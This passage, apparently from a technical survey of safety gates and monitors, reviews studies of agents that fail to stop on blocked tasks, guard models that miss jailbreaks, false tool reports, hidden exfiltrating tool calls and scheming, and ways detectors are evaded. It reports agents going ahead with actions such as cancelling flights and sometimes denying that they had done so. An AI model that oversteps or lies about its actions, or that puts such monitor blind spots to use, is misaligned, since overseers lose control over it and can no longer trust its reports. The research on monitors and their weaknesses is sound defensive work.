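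The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked for help when its top action probability was low. Under the other, it asked at each step with a fixed probability. More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the changes studied in most OOD research. The fixed-probability rule works because an agent that hasn't found the coin keeps playing and eventually asks. It would be much less useful if running to the wall did immediate harm.

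Plaut also reports mathematical results for agents whose mistakes may be irreparable. With a mentor, an agent can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Without one, it can use a safe fallback and gradually try situations slightly farther from those it knows. The first result requires exact measurements of how similar two situations are, and the second assumes that rewards do not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. Real agents may not meet these conditions. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that falling back from an AI system to a conventional one at a safety threshold works in many settings but limits what the AI can do.

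Asking a supervisor becomes impractical when each one oversees too many agents. Plaut argues that developers shouldn't deploy high-stakes agents that nobody can at least partly supervise, but expects commercial pressure to lead some to deploy them anyway. An alternative that is easy to implement is to tell an agent that it may quit. Across 12 language models and 144 simulated tasks, detailed instructions on when to quit raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment did not test whether a general reminder about safety would have worked as well.

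### Whether agents stop when a task is blocked

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets both tasks right in none of the pairs, and random choice does so in at most 25%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 59.5%.

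On the tasks that agents should not have completed, they declined properly in 60% of runs. In 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 20%, they went ahead anyway, and in nearly 3% they took the action and then claimed they hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A gate has to come before a step like this, because a warning afterwards doesn't restore the booking.

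The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to provide information. In 74% of the cases where a blocker emerged during the work and the agent failed to stop, the evidence had already appeared in a tool's output, so detection was often not the problem.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 64 blocked computer tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed, the agent identified the obstacle in 84% but stopped properly and for the right reason in only 41%. Blockers that emerged during the work were the hardest, although the tests included few of them. A gate that scores only the original request would miss these, so the system needs to check again as it learns more.

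Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software for the agent, leaving the model unchanged. When they rewarded only proper stopping, the success rate on the blocked computer tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94%. But on new customer-service tasks, a search with the same goal left proper stopping at 25% and cut completion of feasible tasks from 59% to 28%. When the search also rewarded finishing feasible tasks, the agent still completed 59% of them and stopped properly on 31% of the blocked ones. There were only 32 blocked tasks, so the rise from 25% to 31% is two more successes.

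## Gates on language models and agents

Developers can run a separate monitor that reads each of an agent's conversations, including its calls to outside tools, and blocks or reports the ones that look wrong. That way, they don't have to rely on the agent to stop itself.

The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. An OOD detector instead measures how closely an input resembles the training data, and needs no examples of harm. A guard model can miss a new kind of harm because nothing like it was labelled unsafe in training. An OOD detector might catch that harm, but it can also flag a harmless conversation for being unusual.

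Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, add the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x).

High scores are suspect here, so the gate flags a conversation when S(x) exceeds the threshold. The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances in these monitors typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard's logits are much smaller.

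Feng and colleagues choose λ using only familiar conversations. Choosing it on examples of unfamiliar harm would defeat the purpose of the detector, which is meant to catch harms that nobody foresaw. They take the largest λ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. Some invented scores show why λ can't be too large.

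| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Sum, λ = 0.1 | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and safe | −4 | 60 | 2 | 56 |
| Slightly unusual but safe | −4 | 75 | 3.5 | 71 |
| Familiar kind of harm | 5 | 60 | 11 | 65 |
| Unfamiliar deception | −4 | 100 | 6 | 96 |

The guard alone can't separate the deceptive conversation from the two safe ones, because all three score −4. With λ = 0.1, a threshold of 5 flags both harmful conversations and neither safe one. With λ = 1, the threshold has to be at least 71 to avoid flagging the slightly unusual safe conversation, so the gate misses the familiar harmful one.

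### A benchmark with known failures left out

Existing guards are hard to test on unfamiliar harm because developers have trained them on vast safety datasets. A tester would have to find several kinds of failure that the datasets lack. Once those failures were published, developers would probably add them to the next round of training.

Feng and colleagues avoided this by training their own monitors and leaving known failures out. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution", and has nothing to do with the materials benchmark of the same name. The guard's training set has about 85,000 conversations. The prompts come from a public collection, a language model wrote replies with a requested level of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful the replies actually were. Seven kinds of failure appear only in the test:

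- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the model to help with something harmful
- false reports about tools, such as telling the user that a playlist exists when the tool returned an error
- hidden tool calls, such as sending the user's data to someone else while answering an unrelated question
- code with security holes
- scheming, in which the written reasoning mentions being evaluated and plans harm
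- extreme sycophancy
- controlling replies, which steer the user towards harmful behaviour.

In the last three, the prompts resemble those in the training set and only the replies are new. The underlying language models' pretraining data probably covered all seven. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly from later training.

They also had a language model check samples of the data for each failure's defining property. It found the property in 93–100% of test conversations and in 0.3–7.8% of the guard's training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the checking model. The highest training figure, 7.8%, was for controlling replies, which the guards also caught most often, so some leakage is hard to rule out. Text length is a less likely confound, since the training and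 test conversations overlap widely in length and reading level.

### Results at 1% false alarms

The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024. Each threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
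| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
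| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall by about seven percentage points. The published averages include familiar harm, which every monitor in the table handled well. The guard with both detectors also did best on the seven unfamiliar, held-out failures, but its recall there was only 39.2%, compared with 31.3% for the guard alone and 29.5% for the five-guard ensemble.

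The ensemble used the highest score from its five guards, in the hope that their scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. But the scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard.

How much the detectors help also depends on how many false alarms the operator tolerates. They raised average recall by only one to two points at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but by four to twelve points at 2%.

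Feng and colleagues also gave general instruction-following models a written set of rules and told them to rate each conversation's compliance from 0 to 100. This caught an average of 18.2% of unsafe conversations on Gemma 2 9B and none on the other five base models. The Gemma model occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, so the threshold had to be extremely low to leave 99% of safe conversations unflagged. Adding a separate rating of the model's own uncertainty to the guard was more useful, with an average recall of 41.2%.

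### Why the detectors miss dishonesty about tools

The guard failed on tool use because tool calls in the training data always succeeded and carried the label "safe". It therefore never learned to treat a false report about a tool call as unsafe.

Perplexity misses these cases because it averages over tokens. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with an average log-loss (the negative log-probability of a token) of 2, for a perplexity of e², or 7.4. If five very surprising tokens have a log-loss of 8, the average rises only to 2.15 and the perplexity to 8.6. If a flattering reply instead contains 60 moderately surprising tokens with a log-loss of 4, the perplexity reaches 13.5. Feng and colleagues found that flattery raised the perplexity of many tokens in their conversations, while a deceptive report about a tool had only a few surprising tokens.

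Mahalanobis distance depends on which distinctions the guard's representation preserves. When Feng and colleagues plotted the representations of a guard built on Qwen2.5-32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies, which were new to the guard, also lay along this line, so the distance barely distinguished them from familiar conversations. A guard can do well in training by learning only where conversations fall on this line, so it can lose other distinctions, much as a cat-and-dog classifier may represent an airplane as a cat.

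Tool deception and insecure code lay farther from the line, and Feng and colleagues report the largest relative gains from the distance score on these two categories. Those gains started from almost nothing, however; recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

Using the language model's representations from before guard training doesn't help. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 44.8% with the guard's representation of the last token and 39.4% with the pretrained model's. Guard training seems to add useful information about safety while discarding other information.

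### Larger guards and more varied training

Larger guards did better. Among monitors built on Qwen2.5, average recall for the guard alone rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. With both detectors, the smallest guard reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter guard alone.

That comparison doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest guard reached 34.8% with both detectors and the largest reached 40.4% alone. With both detectors, the largest reached only 40.8%, well below the middle-sized model's 45.7%. Feng and colleagues used the same training settings for every size and suspect that the largest model needed different ones.

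To test whether more varied training data could make OOD detection unnecessary, Feng and colleagues added some of the held-out failures to the guard's training set. A Gemma 2 9B guard trained on hidden tool calls caught 28% of false reports about tools, up from 0.6%. But those two failures are similar, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of variety in general.

The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same extra examples. In one, they trained six guards, each with one additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained a single guard on all six kinds. They tested both on a seventh kind. If variety itself improves generalisation, the single guard should do better.

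| Failure left out of training | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 69% | 61% |
| False reports about tools | 28% | 31% |
| Hidden tool calls | 24% | 41% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58% | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 59% | 58% |
| Controlling replies | 91% | 89% |

Using a variety of guards helped a great deal with scheming and hidden tool calls but not reliably elsewhere. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%.

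### Harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. The 1% false alarm rate therefore applied only to conversations like those used to set the threshold.

Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance score's reference data cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the reference data vary more. Suppose 10,000 reference conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 50 units away. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance to about 6, which reduces the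 Swahili distance from 50 to about 20.

This repair takes little work once someone has noticed the problem and confirmed that the flagged conversations are harmless. Until then, nearly every Swahili speaker would trigger an alarm, and the same could happen with the next unfamiliar language or topic.

### Safety as closeness to typical use

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, do without a guard and treat any large departure from typical safe use as a possible threat. Their method, T3, works as follows:

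1. Collect about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public datasets of instructions.
2. Turn each prompt into three vectors, using three different text encoders.
3. For each encoder, compute four measures of how a prompt sits among its neighbours, such as how many safe prompts have it within their immediate neighbourhood.
4. Fit a statistical model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, and flag new prompts that fit it poorly.

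T3 did very well on collections of abusive text. On OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets, it flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of the tweets. The commercial Perspective service flagged 51.7%, about 26 times T3's rate. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold improvement on the best competitor, but they compare T3 with a guard that flagged 75.2%, though Perspective did better in their own results. On a set of public comments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, at 14.1% against 17.2%.

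These tests may also overstate T3's accuracy. The safe examples came from the instruction datasets, while the harmful ones came from tweets, comments and other sources. Tweets differ from instructions in more than hostility, so some of T3's success may come from detecting tweets. The same problem affects its results in 14 other languages. T3 learned only from safe English text, and the safe test examples came from the same corpus, so a detector that flagged everything in German would score very well on harmful German prompts. The Swahili result makes this a serious possibility. Two of T3's four measures also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so its scores could change when harmful prompts are rare.

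T3 was much weaker when safe and harmful prompts looked alike. On XSTest, which contrasts dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, its two versions had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.84 for the best guard tested. On HH-RLHF, a collection of preferred and rejected replies, T3 and every other method did little better than guessing. Many of its "safe" replies contain abusive language, and the two replies in a pair may differ by a single word.

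T3 detected a set of jailbreaks disguised as students' questions with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method depends on a carefully chosen set of safe examples. For borderline cases, they recommend adding a model that can reason about the user's intent.

The method adds little running time. When Ganguly and colleagues checked a model's output every 20 tokens, the checks added 1.5% to the total for a batch of 500 prompts and about 6% for a batch of 5,000.

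### Jev as a detector of alignment failures

Developers can also monitor conversations with a typed-decision model, which lets them describe a failure in words instead of collecting examples. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with Jev, TypeSafe AI's typed-decision model. The team included researchers from six universities and one independent researcher, none of whom lists TypeSafe AI as an affiliation.

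The researchers used 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored). Five small open models produced the 7,193 cases. For each benchmark, they asked Jev a standard yes-or-no question about whether the failure had occurred and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

The median AUROC was 0.886 on the 31 benchmarks where this question applied. On 25 of them, Jev beat both text length and a simple word-based classifier trained on the benchmark's own labels. The median was 0.872 on the eight benchmarks with validated labels. It was 0.949 on 20 others, where the labels came mostly from language models and nobody had checked them against human judgments. That figure may be higher partly because models agree with each other about what looks bad.

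Rewording the question to fit each benchmark made almost no difference, with a median gain of 0.006. Extra context helped more, but mainly when it revealed the label. In one sycophancy benchmark, the official label records whether the model's reply was wrong, so giving Jev the correct answer raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.94. When Guo and colleagues instead labelled the cases for sycophancy, by whether the reply had moved towards the user's suggestion, giving Jev the correct answer lowered AUROC from 0.71 to 0.29.

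TypeSafe trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, and its calibration error was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled. The median error within a single benchmark was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated score would show an error of about 0.074 by chance. Pooling cases can cancel errors in opposite directions, as it did for the fire camera's daytime and night-time images.

An operator therefore can't assume that 0.5 is a good threshold. Using ten labelled cases to set the threshold raised the median F1 score from 0.71 to 0.79, although on benchmarks with validated labels it lowered F1 by 0.025. Confidence was more dependable for choosing cases to review. When the researchers kept only the half of the decisions farthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%.

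On one set of jailbreak responses, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the benchmark's usual judge, a version of GPT-4o. It did worse than that judge on responses from GPT-3.5. Across 19 benchmarks that normally use a paid language model as judge, one pass with Jev cost $0.30 instead of $18.96. The study covers one version of Jev, English text and target models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about deception by a frontier model. TypeSafe itself lists indirect meaning and adversarial content among Jev's weaknesses.

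### Calibration of guard models

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on the same items, half harmful and half benign, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The guards were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm in categories outside their documented coverage.

A model could have a low calibration error and still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of benign ones. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, so an operator who checked calibration only on items confirmed as harmful would have missed the problem.

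Temperature scaling cut the general models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. Hu balanced the items so that a model couldn't score well by flagging everything. Harm is much rarer in most real traffic, so a probability calibrated on an even mix would be too high there.

A gate's worst errors are the confident ones, because nobody reviews them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the share of test examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards in its comparison, but their confidence was less reliable, and Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these confident errors than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard uses a generative model to score the text under each label instead of predicting the label directly. It had the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875.

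### Translating internal activity into text

All these monitors work from conversations, so they may miss problems that a model never puts into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

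Some newer tools translate a model's internal representations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One copy of the language model turns a representation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the representation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

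In one audit scenario, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It declined and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning never mentioned a possible test, but the descriptions of its internal activity did. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's own text almost never indicated it in most of them. This matters for any gate whose performance was measured in tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

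A fluent description can still be wrong. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and that automated auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the descriptions.

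Catching problems in live traffic is harder than helping an investigator, who has time to check a surprising description before acting on it. In December 2026, Lindsey called it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity.

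## How misplaced confidence in a gate arises

Operators can trust a gate too much because its benchmark was flawed, its calibration error was low but its resolution was poor, its threshold no longer fits the data, or they forgot how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Even when none of these applies, they can still overtrust it, and most of the remaining causes take effect after people start to rely on the gate.

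### Averages that hide groups

Suppose a speech recogniser gives each of 1,000 recordings a score of 0.9 and transcribes 900 of them correctly. The score is calibrated across the whole set, but the recordings may come from two groups with very different accuracy, like the fire camera's day and night images.

| Speakers | Recordings | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common accent | 900 | 846 | 54 | 94% |
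| Rare accent | 100 | 54 | 46 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Speakers with the rare accent account for a tenth of the recordings and almost half of the errors. Checking a small sample from this group can reveal the problem. If an engineer labels 25 of the rare-accent recordings and finds that the system got 14 right, the 95% confidence interval for the group's accuracy runs from about 35% to 76%, well below 90%.

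With more labels, the engineer can fit a separate map from score to probability for each group. A raw score of 0.9 then becomes 0.94 for one accent and 0.54 for the other, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 diverts the second. But someone has to think of the groups, and the system has to identify which one a recording belongs to. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles many overlapping groups at once, but it still requires a predefined collection of groups and enough labelled cases from each.

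Some differences between groups survive recalibration. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) examines detectors that classify text as written by a person or an AI. One detector, built on the language model ELECTRA, had its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of a reference collection of human text as AI-written. At that threshold, it flagged 40% of formal essays by native English speakers.

According to Smirnov, these detectors mostly measure typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model. AI text and polished formal prose both tend to be predictable. In one test, correcting the grammar of essays by non-native writers raised the detector's probability of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21.

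The impossibility result assumes that the decision to flag a human text depends only on its typicality, s. Recalibration that ignores who wrote the text can't change the order of the scores, so it amounts to choosing a cut-off θ and flagging every text with s ≥ θ. Requiring the detector to catch 90% of AI text fixes θ, and therefore the share of each group's texts that gets flagged. If formal writers' texts are more typical than informal writers' texts, a larger share of them gets flagged. Smirnov proves that the only recalibration that equalises the rates flags texts by chance.

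In an invented example, typicality is normally distributed with variance 1 in each group, and its mean is 3 for AI text, 1.5 for formal human writing and 0 for informal human writing.

| AI text caught | Cut-off | Formal writing flagged | Informal writing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.72 | 41% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 6.7% | 0.1% |

A higher cut-off helps both groups of writers, but the detector then misses half of the AI text. A separate cut-off of 3.22 for formal writing would lower its false-positive rate to 4.3%, but would catch only 41% of the AI text it applied to.

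The real detector involved a similar tradeoff. When set to catch 90% of text from AI models absent from its training, it also flagged 69% of formal human writing from other sources. Calibrating on formal essays cut their false-positive rate from 68% to 42% in another test, but using such methods aggressively raised the rate for a different group to as much as 80%.

The proof assumes that typicality is the only factor, but Smirnov describes it as the dominant one. The bias was also much milder when the AI text and the human writing came from familiar sources. Two detectors that adjust for how predictable a text should be, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, did not rank formal writing as more machine-like than informal writing. Binoculars was weaker at detection, however. At a matched false-alarm rate, it caught 16% of text from unfamiliar AI models, while a trained detector caught 97%. Schools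 and employers who want both fairness and detection therefore need evidence beyond the score, such as earlier drafts of an essay.

### Blind spots that the gate shares with the model

Smirnov also combined several detectors and found that no combination removed the bias, because the detectors relied on much the same signal. Any gate that uses the model's own representation has this problem. For example, if a fire camera's network encodes steam the same way as smoke, the gate cannot tell them apart.

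Ordinary tests can make such a gate look much better than it is. Suppose the camera mislabels 100 of every 1,000 images, and the gate caught 80% of errors in a test without steam. The operator expects 20 errors to get through. But if steam causes half of the errors in use and the gate catches none of these, it stops 40 of the other 50 errors and lets 60 through in total.

To find a shared blind spot, an engineer needs errors found without using the gate, such as through complaints or a second sensor. If the gate flagged 80% of test errors but only 40% of the errors found independently, it is probably missing whole kinds of error. The engineer can then train two simple classifiers to separate labelled steam from labelled smoke, one on the network's representation and the other on an unrelated model's. If only the second classifier succeeds, a better formula for the score won't help.

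The remedy is to give the gate evidence that the model doesn't use. An air sampler could check the fire camera, much as a language identifier could check Whisper. A second network trained on the same images helps less, for the same reasons that limit ensembles.

### Accepted errors that nobody sees

Reviewers normally see only the cases that a gate diverts. When the gate accepts a wrong answer, the operator may never record the error, so the gate seems to catch every known error.

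A random audit of accepted cases corrects this. For example, a gate might receive 10,000 cases, divert 1,000 and accept 9,000. Reviewers would check all the diverted cases and a random 2% of the accepted ones.

| | Cases | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Accepted | 9,000 | 180 | 9 | 450 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,180 | 309 | 750 |

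Each audited case stands for 50 accepted ones, so 9 errors in the audit suggest about 450 among all the accepted cases. The gate caught roughly 300 of 750 errors, or 40%. Without the audit, the operator would have known only about the 300 errors the gate caught.

The general estimate divides each error by the chance that a reviewer would see the case:

estimated errors = Σ wrong_i / π_i.

Here wrong_i is 1 if reviewed case i is an error and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the case is reviewed, which is 1 for diverted cases and 0.02 for accepted ones. Engineers should use the same weights when they retrain the model or recalibrate the score on reviewed cases. In the example, errors make up 26% of reviewed cases but 7.5% of all cases, so an unweighted calibration would make the system look far less accurate than it is on ordinary inputs.

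An audit of 180 cases is still imprecise, since nine errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 2.5% to 9% among accepted cases. Finding rare errors takes far larger samples. If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, even an audit of 3,000 has only a 95% chance of including at least one. Operators can review more of the cases near the threshold, where errors are usually more common, as long as every accepted case has some chance of review. Otherwise the audit would miss the most confident errors. Reviewers should also not know which cases the gate accepted, because knowing could influence their judgement.

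### Optimising against the score

A score that works on ordinary answers can fail when something selects answers for their high scores. For example, a gate might accept 5% of wrong answers. If a system can retry a question until an answer passes, and every attempt is wrong with an independent 5% chance of passing, the same gate has a 64% chance of accepting a wrong answer within 20 attempts.

Training on the gate's score has the same effect, but more thoroughly. When developers reward a model for answers that pass, they reinforce good answers as well as any features that make the gate accept bad ones. The usual sign is that the acceptance rate rises while accuracy in a random audit stays flat or falls. Developers can reduce the problem by limiting retries and keeping the gate's score out of the training reward.

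*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a forum post about advanced AI planners, proposes a further safeguard. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Machine-learning engineers detect overfitting by testing a model on validation data not used in its training. The post suggests a similar check for goals. The designers would describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give the planner some of these descriptions as its target and keep the rest to check its plan.

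In one example, the target is hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. The held-back checks include normal energy use, no loud noises and no change in the number of people in the house. Plans are not optimised to pass these checks, so if a plan meets the target but fails a check, the designers have evidence that the target has a loophole.

According to the post, designers who keep rewriting the target until a plan passes are in effect training on the validation checks, and a planner with information about the checks may try to get around them. To address the second problem, the post proposes an agent whose goal is to pursue the target if it is correctly specified and to shut down otherwise. To find out which applies, the agent generates a plan as if no check existed, then tests it. The planning process must have no information that a check will follow, a condition the post calls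 a "load bearing assumption".

Another objection was that people want AI to find clever, unexpected solutions, and a system that blocks exploits will block some of these too. The author replied that the checks should contain only things people really want. That answers the objection for a ban on loud noises. But the post also includes a check that the planner must use the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out good coffee from elsewhere. Another commenter doubted that the agent would want an honest result. The author compared the agent to a patient, who has no reason to rig a medical test because the result determines what to do next. The commenter answered that an honest result is useful only to an agent that already wants what people want.

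For most gates, the basic idea works without the conditional goal. A team can keep a second score and a set of labelled cases that nobody uses for training, tuning or choosing between versions. The team has to use them sparingly, because picking the best of many versions by the reserved score also optimises for that score. If the main score improves and the reserved one doesn't, the improvement is suspect.

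### Worst-case inputs

An attacker can optimise an input against a gate directly. Take a simple score s(x) = w·x + b that rises with familiarity, where x lists the values of every pixel. Changing each value by at most ε can raise the score by as much as

ε · Σ |w_i|.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the weights average 0.05 in size, changing each value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, can add 1.54 to the score. Few people would notice the change. ODIN makes the same kind of change, but an attacker does it to make an unfamiliar image pass.

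Attackers can follow a deep network's gradients in small steps, even though the network is not linear. Detectors that separate ordinary test images almost perfectly can do worse than guessing under such attacks. Some evasion takes less skill. When Smirnov raised a language model's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices less predictable, 86 of 100 texts that a detector had previously caught passed as human.

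Certified detectors come with a mathematical guarantee that covers a defined set of changes to the input. One method replaces each pixel value with the range it could take and passes these ranges through the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges at the last layer give a ceiling on the score. If that ceiling is below the gate's threshold, no permitted change to the image can get it accepted. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained classifiers to keep this ceiling low around unfamiliar images.

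The guarantee applies to each image separately. A certified rate of 60% on a test set means that the gate provably diverts 60% of those images under any change within the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, or rotation if the limit applies only to pixel values. It also doesn't ensure that an unaltered input of a new kind gets a low score, so the gate can still mistake steam for smoke. The ranges also tend to widen from layer to layer, and training a network to keep them narrow can make it worse at its ordinary task. Developers who can't get a useful certificate can at least test the gate with attacks designed against it, hide the exact score from users and limit repeated attempts.

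### Deference to a displayed number

Many gates rely on a person to catch what the software misses, but the software's advice can make people less likely to notice a problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that announced events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97%. When a gate accepts a case, people may likewise miss a problem because the acceptance suggests that there is nothing to check.

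Experts can also defer to an AI system's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

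Showing a confidence score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict others' incomes with help from a model. Confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the model, but did not make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. People who adjust their trust to the score will also be misled when the score is wrong.

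An operator can measure deference to the score by adding known errors to the review queue and showing a high score to some reviewers and no score to others. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 errors without the score and 30 with it, showing the score is making review worse. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested such designs with 199 people and found that the designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an operator who chooses by user satisfaction may pick a less effective one.

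### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether a deployed gate of this kind works adequately in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is driver-assistance software that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, using only cameras to see the road. Its "degradation detection system" is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

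NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation in October 2024, described the problem as a failure of "system engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency had narrowed the problem to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

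This is the agency's account of particular crashes, and the agency has not found that the vehicles have a safety defect. It says that the data "raise concerns", and a later letter to Tesla still refers to an "alleged defect". Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been equipped with it.

NHTSA also reports that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either detected no problem or warned the driver too late. In each of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes suggest that the detector and the driving software tend to fail together, but they can't establish this on their own. A drive in which the detector warned the driver in time usually produces no crash report, so the reports would contain mostly joint failures even if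 the two failed independently. In its letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how the system identifies obscured vision and which conditions it cannot recognise.

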